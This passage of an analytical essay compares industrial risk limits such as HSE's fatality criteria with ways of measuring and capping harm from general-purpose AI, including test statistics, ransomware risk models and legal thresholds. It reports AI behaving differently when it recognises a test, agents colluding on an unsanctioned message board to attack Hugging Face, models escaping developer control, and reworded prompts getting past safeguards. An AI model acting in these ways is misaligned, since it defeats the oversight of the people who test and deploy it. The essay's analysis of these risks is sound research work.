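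If the deaths are from cancer, HSE doubles the value, so the benefit becomes £4 million and the ratio falls to 1.25. HSE believed that people would pay more to avoid dying of cancer but planned research to check this. HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* says it is well known that people fear some causes of death considerably more than others.

In constrained decision-making terms, the £1 million is a penalty weight and the 1 in 10,000 is a budget. The British system needs both, because a penalty weight alone would allow a company to expose a few neighbours to a very high risk if the benefits to everyone else were large enough.

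Cost also explains why HSE gives stricter advice about proposed homes. Refusing permission for them costs little compared with making an existing plant safer. HSE advises against most significant housing developments near a hazardous plant if the risk to a resident would be above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the upper limit for the public. It could therefore advise against building a house even where people already live legally with the same risk.

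### Why fifty deaths at once get their own limit

A limit on individual risk doesn't depend on whether people die one at a time or together. Suppose that 10,000 people near a plant each have a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed by it each year, so that one of them dies in an average year. If all the deaths come from accidents that kill 50 people, one will happen about once in 50 years. Each person's risk is within the limit for the public, but HSE would consider the plant intolerable. For a single major industrial activity, it proposes that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The chance at this plant is 100 times higher.

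HSE took the criterion from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames with a large population nearby. After a safety study and improvements, Parliament discussed the remaining risk and ministers judged it just tolerable. HSE's earlier document describes that risk as a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties, but the later one applies the same probability to 50 or more deaths. Casualties may include the injured, so the figures don't necessarily conflict, but the published numbers don't show how HSE got from one to the other.

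Estimates of such rare accidents are also uncertain. In 1988 HSE suggested that a programme of 20 modern reactors might be about ten times less likely than Canvey Island to cause a comparable accident. In 1992, after taking more account of human error, it estimated that 20 to 50 reactors would be about as likely as Canvey Island to cause one. A limit of 1 in 5,000 is hard to enforce precisely if a better model of human behaviour can change the estimate that much.

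A disaster can reasonably count as more than the sum of its deaths. A major nuclear accident could make land and buildings unusable and affect health for generations. People who live nearby may be unable to escape it, and it can shock society much more than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. HSE wanted to measure this "total detriment" directly but had no agreed way to do so, so it used accidents of a given size as a reference instead.

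The opposing view is that a death is equally bad whether or not others die on the same day. If a regulator spends heavily on preventing rare disasters, it may neglect small accidents that kill more people in total. *Risk within reason* argues that society often gives too much weight to unlikely but striking risks and puts too little effort into reducing ordinary ones such as driving. If the reason for caution is the extra harm a disaster does to land, health and society, a regulator could estimate that harm separately instead of using a stricter limit on deaths as a rough substitute.

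A regulator gives extra weight to mass deaths only if the permitted frequency of accidents falls faster than the number of deaths rises. The FAA allows a failure that could kill a small number of people, other than the flight crew, a probability of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. For a failure that could kill many, the limit is a hundred times lower. If the smaller accident kills 2 people and the larger one kills 200, both limits allow the same average number of deaths per flight-hour, so the lower limit doesn't treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total.

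### Did anyone agree to the existing risks?

A weakness of limits based on accident records is that people may never have consented to the recorded risks. HSE's limit for workers reflects what miners and roofers "accepted", but some of them may have had no safer job available. Airline passengers in the 1960s did not choose the accident rate from which regulators derived the limit of one in a billion. Participants in the 1978 survey thought most current risks were too high, which is some evidence that people can live with a risk without agreeing to it.

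HSE can reply that its upper limits don't entitle anyone to impose that much risk, because the duty to reduce risk continues below them. Existing risks therefore set only the maximum. But someone whose risk is expensive to reduce may remain near the limit for years, and the justification for the limit is still that other people ran similar risks.

A better reply is that individual consent is the wrong test for risks that many people share. A dam endangers those who live below it and benefits people far away, and nobody could build one if every neighbour had a veto. HSE accepts that people do not bear such risks voluntarily, and concludes that public discussion, representative institutions and the law have to decide. It invited comments on its 1988 document, published them, and revised the text after the Hinkley Point inquiry examined it. This gives the limits some democratic support, although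 a majority can still vote for a risk that falls mostly on a minority. The upper limit protects that minority, which is why HSE applies it regardless of the benefits to everyone else, except in exceptional cases.

Surveys can ask people directly what risk they accept, but few people have a settled opinion on whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable and 1 in 5,000 is not. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) discuss whether "socially acceptable" thresholds exist and doubt that formal methods can resolve public controversies over risk. A survey can show that people object to a type of risk, or want it reduced, without providing a defensible number.

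Britain is still debating who should decide what risk is tolerable. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent group appointed by the government, reported that many in the industry blame the interpretation of "reasonably practicable" for excessive caution, cost and delay. Its final report, according to Nuclear Engineering International, recommended that the government define the national standard for tolerable risk instead of leaving this to individual regulators. In March 2026, the UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) promised an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework. ONR, the nuclear regulator, expects the new methods to be fully in use by mid-2027, according to its statement *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026).

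## Whether harms from general-purpose AI can be measured

Regulators could base fatality limits on decades of accident records. For general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and software agents that can attempt almost any computer task, the right way to measure a harm depends on how often it occurs. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, testers can run enough conversations to count the failures. They can't count AI-enabled catastrophes this way because none have happened yet, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Analysts have to break the risk into parts and combine estimates of each.

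### How many tests it takes

If an AI fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A limit of 1 in 100 requires about 300 tests without a failure, and a limit of 1 in a million requires about 3 million. If the AI fails once in n tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the limit of 1 in a million requires about 4.7 million tests.

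A limit on failures per conversation doesn't cap the total number of failures, just as a limit per flight-hour doesn't, because the total also depends on use. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had one conversation a week and one in a million conversations went badly wrong, there would be 1,200 failures a week. With ten conversations each, there would be 12,000.

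Someone also has to judge whether each answer is harmful, and with millions of answers, a program has to do it. If the program misses half of the harmful answers, 3 million tests with no answers flagged support a limit of 2 in a million instead of 1 in a million. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people will have to check about 3,000 false alarms.

The measured failure rate also depends on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1 in 1,000 medical questions and 1 in a million other questions. If 1 per cent of questions are medical, it fails about 11 times in a million. If 10 per cent are medical, it fails about 101 times in a million. A test with 1 per cent medical questions would therefore understate the failure rate about ninefold if 10 per cent of users' questions were medical, even if every failure in the test were counted correctly.

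### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposed certifying AI systems in two stages. First, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input variation the certificate covers, such as typing errors or glare on a camera. Then a tester calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ.

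Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen. Separating the stages makes this value judgment public instead of leaving it to whoever designs the test. Anyone can repeat the test against the same δ and ε, and an outside body can run it without seeing how the system works internally.

The proposed test, called RoMA, does more than count failures. For a braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, it works like this:

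1. The tester takes a photo that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, the tester records how much confidence the system gives to the most likely wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after rescaling, the tester uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win, even if none did in the sample.
4. The tester repeats this for many photos, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

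The braking example is an illustration, not a real product's certification. It divides the limit used in aviation, one in a billion per hour, among several conditions, weighted by how common each is. With invented numbers, glare might affect 10 per cent of driving and a scratched lens 1 per cent, while electronic noise is always present. Limits of 4, 20 and 0.4 in a billion per hour for these conditions would together reach the overall limit, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.4 = 1.

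A limit this strict is very hard to verify. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

At a billion tests per second, that would take about 73 years. Counting failures would take about 4.6 billion tests without a failure. Extrapolating from a bell curve takes far fewer tests, but the curve has to be accurate at its extreme end, where the tester has no data.

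The evidence for the method doesn't extend to rates as low as one in a billion. In one check on text with random typing errors, its estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. That is accurate enough to check a limit of 1 in 100, but the error is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion. With such text, language models' scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the method then can't support a formal certificate. For chatbots, fixing the limit publicly before the test is therefore more useful than the test itself, and a regulator could combine this step with simple counting.

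### From failed tests to harm in real use

Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request, without any change in meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying in 5 to 20 per cent of cases. A chatbot that passes a test with one wording may therefore fail it with another. This figure measures the models' inconsistency but not the resulting harm, which also depends on how many people make such requests and what they do with the answers.

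Incident reports are closer to real harm, but they usually omit the number of uses, which is needed to calculate a rate. Five hundred reported incidents could come from a million conversations or from a billion. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also warned that reporting is selective, and that records often show that something happened but not what the AI contributed.

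A company could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of real conversations. It would also need to follow up with some of the users, because a chat log rarely shows whether someone acted on bad advice. Both steps raise privacy problems that a laboratory test avoids.

### Estimating the damage from AI-assisted ransomware

Researchers have begun to build quantitative risk models for harms that are too rare or too complex to count in tests. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, which the research organisation SaferAI developed with outside experts. Each covers one combination of attacker, target and method. In the most thoroughly studied scenario, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom of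 around $100,000.

The expected damage per year is

number of groups × attacks per group × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

The researchers first estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. Even the number of groups takes some guesswork. They assume that three large ransomware services have 150 affiliates each and five smaller ones have 50 each, for a total of 700. They assume about a third of these, rounded to 200, are groups of the right size and skill. They estimate that far fewer match the whole scenario, most likely 10, with a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40.

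They divide the chance of success into steps, all of which the attackers have to complete. Without AI, attackers have a 70 per cent chance of gaining higher access rights, a 65 per cent chance of then spreading through the network, and an 80 per cent chance of deploying the ransomware. The chance of completing all three steps is about 36 per cent.

Next, experts estimate how much AI would change each factor. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts judged, for example, how likely the group would be to complete a step if its AI could solve a particular hacking exercise and all easier ones. The exercises came from Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real software flaws.

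A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second round of estimates. This procedure is a version of the Delphi method, a standard way of collecting expert judgments.

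A computer combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which means repeated random sampling. It picks an expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and starts again. After many rounds, the results form a spread of possible yearly losses. For quantities such as the number of groups, the average of a range is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

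If the range ran from 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, the average would be 13.5. The average is higher than the most likely value because the range extends further above 10 than below it.

Because the factors are multiplied together, a small increase in each can greatly increase the total damage. Suppose that 10 groups each make 20 attacks a year, 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The yearly damage is $5 million. If AI raised all four factors by half, the damage would be about $25 million, five times as high.

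Errors multiply too. If each of four factors is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If all the errors go in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 16. The errors may well go in the same direction, because an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten factors form 45 pairs that could be linked in this way, and Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence. The ransomware model avoids part of the problem by drawing all the factors in a round from the same expert and tying them to the same test scores.

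### How far apart the estimates are

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some answers were hard to explain. One expert's value for attackers with AI was only a third of the value for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

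Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should give wider ranges if they recognise how uncertain they are. Some did so consistently, while others hardly did at all, so their stated confidence isn't a reliable guide to how much weight each answer deserves. This doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, because the process takes weeks or months. For the rest, Murray and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while playing five kinds of security specialist, and one human expert reviewed the results. In the ransomware scenario, where they used both methods, the AI's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates could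 be more than ten times the increase based on the AI's.

Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The AI's answers also agreed with each other more than the people's did, but this may only be because one AI playing five roles is less diverse than nine people. Jackson and colleagues observe that asking AI to estimate the risks of AI is somewhat circular.

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, it was lower. The explanation in the simulated experts' responses was that the AI of the time might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates of damage without AI. The narrower ranges cut off the high values and lowered the average, so at least part of the apparent reduction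 in damage comes from the method.

In the simulations based on human estimates, by contrast, a few very large losses pulled the average above the middle half of outcomes. An AI could therefore exceed a limit on average damage but stay within the same limit applied to the median. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Networks of causes

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each item depends on the items that lead to it. The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, but each follows a single type of attack. The Berkeley network is broader. It is meant to cover attackers, AI abilities and defences together, and to give the probability that a threat crosses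 a set limit. The case study is phishing, where AI can write and personalise fraudulent messages but can also help block them.

A network makes it easy to add new evidence. Suppose that analysts see a 20 per cent chance that a new AI model would greatly help phishers. They run a test that such a model would pass 90 per cent of the time and a harmless one 30 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the probability rises to

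(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43 per cent.

The analysts can see how much the test changed their estimate, and anyone who disagrees with the 20 per cent can use another figure.

But the number of probabilities grows quickly. An item with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination, and there is little data to estimate them from. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

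### Pricing an AI disaster like a terrorist attack

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government faced a similar lack of data about terrorism. Since 2016 the Treasury has partly filled this gap with a yearly "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes the same exercise for AI.

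In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. Officials specify the place, the types of buildings and how long the cloud service takes to recover. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and injury claims, and a third party combines their answers. All but the smallest insurers in the market must take part. One estimate of total losses from an attack on nuclear power plants was over $240 billion.

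Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers are experienced in this kind of calculation and that the losses would often be familiar. A hospital that loses the use of its computers has similar costs whether a person or an AI attacked it. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Repeating the exercise would also build expertise.

The data call estimates the damage if an attack happens, but not the probability of one. A $240 billion loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 averages $240 million a year. At 1 in 100,000, the average is $2.4 million. The lack of a probability weakens the claim by Carpenter and colleagues that the discipline of underwriting would reduce the emphasis on the least plausible disasters, because insurers can correct an exaggerated loss but officials choose the scenario.

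To price AI risk, insurers need data on how often losses happen and how large they are. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, both are missing. The think tank proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system for reporting aviation safety problems. The database would help most with common losses. The probability of an unprecedented disaster would still have to come from a risk model or expert judgment.

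### Attackers, updates and AI that recognises a test

A failure rate from random testing doesn't show how often a system will fail when someone is looking for failures. If one wording in a million gets past a chatbot's safeguards, an attacker whose program tries 100,000 a day will find one that works in about ten days on average. The attacker can then use it every time and share it with others. RoMA leaves out such attacks by design.

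Murray and colleagues instead assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. This avoids having to estimate how well safeguards work, but it overstates the risk if the safeguards work well. To correct for this, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which experts would also have to estimate.

AI models also change, so Levy and Perl would require a new test after every significant update. That is practical if the test is automatic, but not if experts have to give new estimates each time. The SaferAI method avoids this by linking the experts' estimates to benchmark scores, so a new AI model needs only a new score. But once AI can solve every exercise in a benchmark, the score can't rise any further, even if the danger keeps increasing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already solved 55 per cent of Cybench by October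 2025.

An AI that recognises a test can make any score misleading, a concern workshop participants also raised. Suppose an AI never fails when it recognises a test but otherwise fails in 1 in 1,000 cases. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, its measured failure rate will be 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of its rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. The tester has to make the tests harder to distinguish from real use, or check a sample of real use.

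### When failures happen together

The 3/n rule requires independent tests. If a tester creates 3 million tests by rewording 3,000 questions, and the wording makes no difference to the result, they count as only 3,000 independent tests. They then support a limit of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million. Wording does sometimes change the result, so the limit that such a set of tests supports lies somewhere between the two.

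A more serious problem is that failures in real use can depend on one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. If each agent had decided separately, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining, we would expect about one to join, and 700 would have been practically impossible.

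Testers would therefore have learned little about this danger from a failure rate for single agents, just as the separate failure rates of two aircraft pumps are a poor guide to the risk of losing both if they depend on the same pipe. Testers would have to run large groups of agents and count each group as one test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups fail, they would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 3.6 million agents at 1,200 per group. The runs can also be dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

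### Harms with no common unit

Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars so that they can compare their nine scenarios, although they note that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm, damage reputations and kill people. British regulators convert deaths into money, but many other harms have no accepted monetary value. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists deceptive content, cyberattacks and biased outputs that deepen inequality among the risks of advanced AI. To add these up, someone would have to decide, for example, how many misled voters are as bad as one ransomware attack.

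One alternative is to rate harms in broad categories. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK's National Risk Register does this to compare risks as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. But someone still has to decide which harms belong in the same category. Separate limits for deaths, money and other harms would avoid converting one kind of harm into another, but would leave some harms without a number.

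### Are rough estimates better than none?

Companies already decide whether to release AI models, usually by testing them for dangerous abilities. Touzet and colleagues argue that the scores from these tests should feed into a risk estimate rather than replace it, because they don't show how likely or how severe harm would be. A company that only measures abilities can't tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk. To build even a poor risk model, a company has to write down its assumptions, so critics can dispute specific ones, such as the number of criminal groups or the chance of spreading through a network.

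The history of nuclear power gives some reason for optimism about measuring harms from AI. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a severe reactor accident from the failure rates of parts. Critics disputed its figures, and the US regulator partly withdrew its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that had worried regulators, and the accident at Three Mile Island later that year developed from such faults. However, reactor engineers knew the parts of their machines and had data on how often many of them failed, while nobody has a similar list of parts for a large AI model.

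A detailed risk model can also make a guess look like a measurement. Participants in the workshop doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when the data are so poor. Experts who can't say how much damage AI-assisted ransomware will cause next year may be no better at estimating fifty inputs to that figure, and the analyst who decides how to multiply the inputs adds more assumptions. It would be worth also asking the same experts to estimate the total directly, to see whether it agrees with the model's result.

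Jackson and colleagues favour using several rough models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the damage but all rank one safeguard above another, a company has a good reason to start with the higher-ranked one. A ranking isn't enough to check whether a risk is within a limit, which requires an estimate of the risk's size and preferably an upper bound on it.

Current models of harm from AI don't provide an upper bound, because they cover only some of the ways in which AI could cause harm. Participants in the workshop therefore suggested treating many of the results as lower bounds. A reliable lower bound could show that an AI exceeds a limit, but not that it stays within one. The SaferAI estimates may not be reliable lower bounds. They leave out new kinds of attack, which lowers the total, but they also assume that defences don't improve and that safeguards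 don't work, which raises it, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five guard against the worst outcomes by combining probability estimates with firm requirements, such as the aviation rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. It is hard to guarantee that current AI meets such requirements, because developers train it on data instead of designing each part, and can't fully explain how it works. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI whose safety can be proved.

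## Where numeric limits for general-purpose AI come from

Estimates of the risk from general-purpose AI are still rough, but lawmakers and companies have written numbers into laws and safety policies. Most of these numbers set how large a disaster must be before a rule applies, and very few set a limit on its probability.

### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as "foreseeable and material" risks that a developer's model will contribute to harm above a set threshold. An analysis by the California Assembly gives the threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

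The harm has to come from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists three kinds that count: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or evades the control of its developer or user.

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it has the same definition as California's law, which means New York roughly halved its casualty figure to match California's.

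The definition includes no reason for setting the line at 50. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes such thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Such a compromise can give a number democratic support, but it isn't evidence about harm.

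The definition also contains value judgments that are easy to miss. A serious injury counts as much as a death. If 50 casualties are as bad as $1 billion in damage, one casualty is equivalent to about $20 million in damage, far more than the £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001. And because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that contributed to 10,000 deaths across a thousand separate incidents, with ten deaths in each, would not reach the threshold.

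Companies can set different thresholds in their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California law but wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Defining a catastrophe without capping its probability

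HSE's criterion for a major industrial site caps the probability of an accident that kills 50 or more people at 1 in 5,000 a year. The American AI laws use a similar figure for the size of the disaster, but instead of giving a probability they require the risk to be "foreseeable and material". Under that wording, one developer could count only risks of at least 1 in 100 a year as material, while another could count risks as low as 1 in 10,000.

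The AI company xAI chose another type of limit in its 2025 risk management framework, based on how often a model fails a test. Before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Its dishonesty rate must also be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict their own answers to neutral questions.

Testers can measure these rates. By the 3/n rule, about 60 refusals in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that a model meets the first limit. But if each rewording of a forbidden question has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tries 20 wordings has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The limit on dishonesty is even harder to interpret. MASK is designed to provoke lies, so a model that fails almost half of it may be far more honest in ordinary use,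 and the 1 in 2 limit doesn't correspond to any known amount of harm.

| Number | Source | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations in training | EU AI Act | Identifies models that may pose systemic risk |
| More than 10²⁶ operations in training | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | Determines which models the law covers |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | Defines a catastrophe |
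| Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | xAI | Sets a pass mark on a test |
| Dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases | xAI | Sets a pass mark on a test |
| At most 1 in 5,000 a year | HSE, for accidents that kill 50 or more | Caps a probability |

The amount of computation used to train a model is an even weaker indicator of harm than a test score. Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful only as a first filter for models that need closer examination. Its advantage is that a developer can forecast it before training begins.

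### How Anthropic's draft bill reused California's numbers

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

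The draft takes its figures from California's SB 53, which uses them to determine which risks a developer has to assess and disclose. The draft instead uses them to limit when the government may step in. Its blocking power wouldn't apply if a model were about to help someone kill 30 people.

Critics objected to the rest of the test as much as to the numbers. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), officials would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, which Mowshowitz called an "absurdly high bar". The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines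 its ‘safety first’ approach*).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came directly from California law. He added that it wouldn't absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The threshold's origin doesn't justify its new use, because a state can reasonably ask for reports on risks above a certain size without implying that the government should be unable to stop smaller ones.

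Mowshowitz argues that the thresholds were always too high, and that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face have strengthened the case for changing them. Such a break-in can reveal a serious loss of control while causing much less than $1 billion in damage.

Cimino also defended the demanding court test. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody can use the power when it is needed. He compared this power to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz also takes the risk of abuse seriously, but thinks the comparison is wrong because some mistakes with advanced AI could be impossible to undo. He would let the government block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

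Lowering the casualty figure might change little if the risk still had to be imminent. Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. The attack could still be far away when a model gives the crucial advice, so the government might have to wait to act until the attacker already had it.

The draft would also make the numbers hard to change. Hashim notes that the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model and that state laws such as SB 53 would lose their force, so stricter rules would need an act of Congress. Anthropic (2026) had been more flexible four months earlier in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which recommended a definition in line with SB 53 and described the harm only as "significant death, injury, or damage". Anthropic expected that the requirements would need adjusting as understanding of AI improved.

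### Why most companies limit abilities

Company safety policies usually rely on capability thresholds. A company might decide, for example, that a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus needs stronger protection against theft and misuse before the company goes ahead.

The main attraction is that testers can observe what a model can do. To estimate the risk, they would also have to know how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled those people are and how well society can defend itself. Governments may have intelligence on these questions that companies lack, while companies know more about the models and how people use them.

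The European Union takes a similar approach. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires measurable tiers of risk, defined by a model's capabilities, and companies may also include risk estimates. Each company proposes its own tiers, so the code doesn't set a common European limit on the probability of a disaster.

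Companies have mostly set capability thresholds by asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that harm is. Such a threshold may be needlessly strict if few people have access to the model or society has good defences, and too lenient if many people are ready to misuse the model.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many of the thresholds in the policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

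The ratings reflect how little the companies had committed to in writing and don't measure how safely they behaved. SaferAI, which ran the study, favours quantitative risk management and helped to develop the standard it applied, and the scoring involved judgment. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so the low scores weren't simply due to an impossible standard.

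Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 gives a court something definite to check, unlike a promise to keep it "acceptable".

### The case for stating the risk itself

The strongest reason to state a limit as a risk is that it then directly limits the harm people care about. A company's capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may look equally strict but allow very different numbers of expected deaths. If the company states both risks in the same unit, it can set consistent limits and put its effort where it prevents the most harm.

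Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates would make this possible even without a limit. But a company commits to a limit in advance, which helps because after spending heavily on a model, it has strong incentives to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A risk limit also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, so regulators don't have to prescribe methods that may soon be out of date.

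However, a company whose limit is fixed in advance may be tempted to choose optimistic assumptions when it estimates the risk, and outsiders may find them hard to challenge because the uncertainty is so large. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in external assessors and giving each a different part of the problem. For a biological attack, one could estimate how AI affects coming up with the idea, another how it affects getting hold of the pathogen, and others how it affects the remaining steps up to release. No assessor would then know which estimate keeps the total under the limit, though whoever combines the estimates could still work it out.

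Another objection is that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, which people can use in many ways that the supplier cannot foresee or prevent. Koessler and colleagues accept this concern but conclude that regulators should specify which effects count instead of giving up on limits. They think the case for holding the developer to a limit is strongest when one event could cause large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user.

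American lawmakers have differed on who should have legal duties. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers, whereas California's earlier bill SB 1047, which never became law, also covered auditors and providers of computing power.

There is also no agreed level of acceptable risk. A company that releases a model without stating a number has still judged some level of risk acceptable, but other people can't see what that level is.

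Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to use directly. An invented example shows how this could work.

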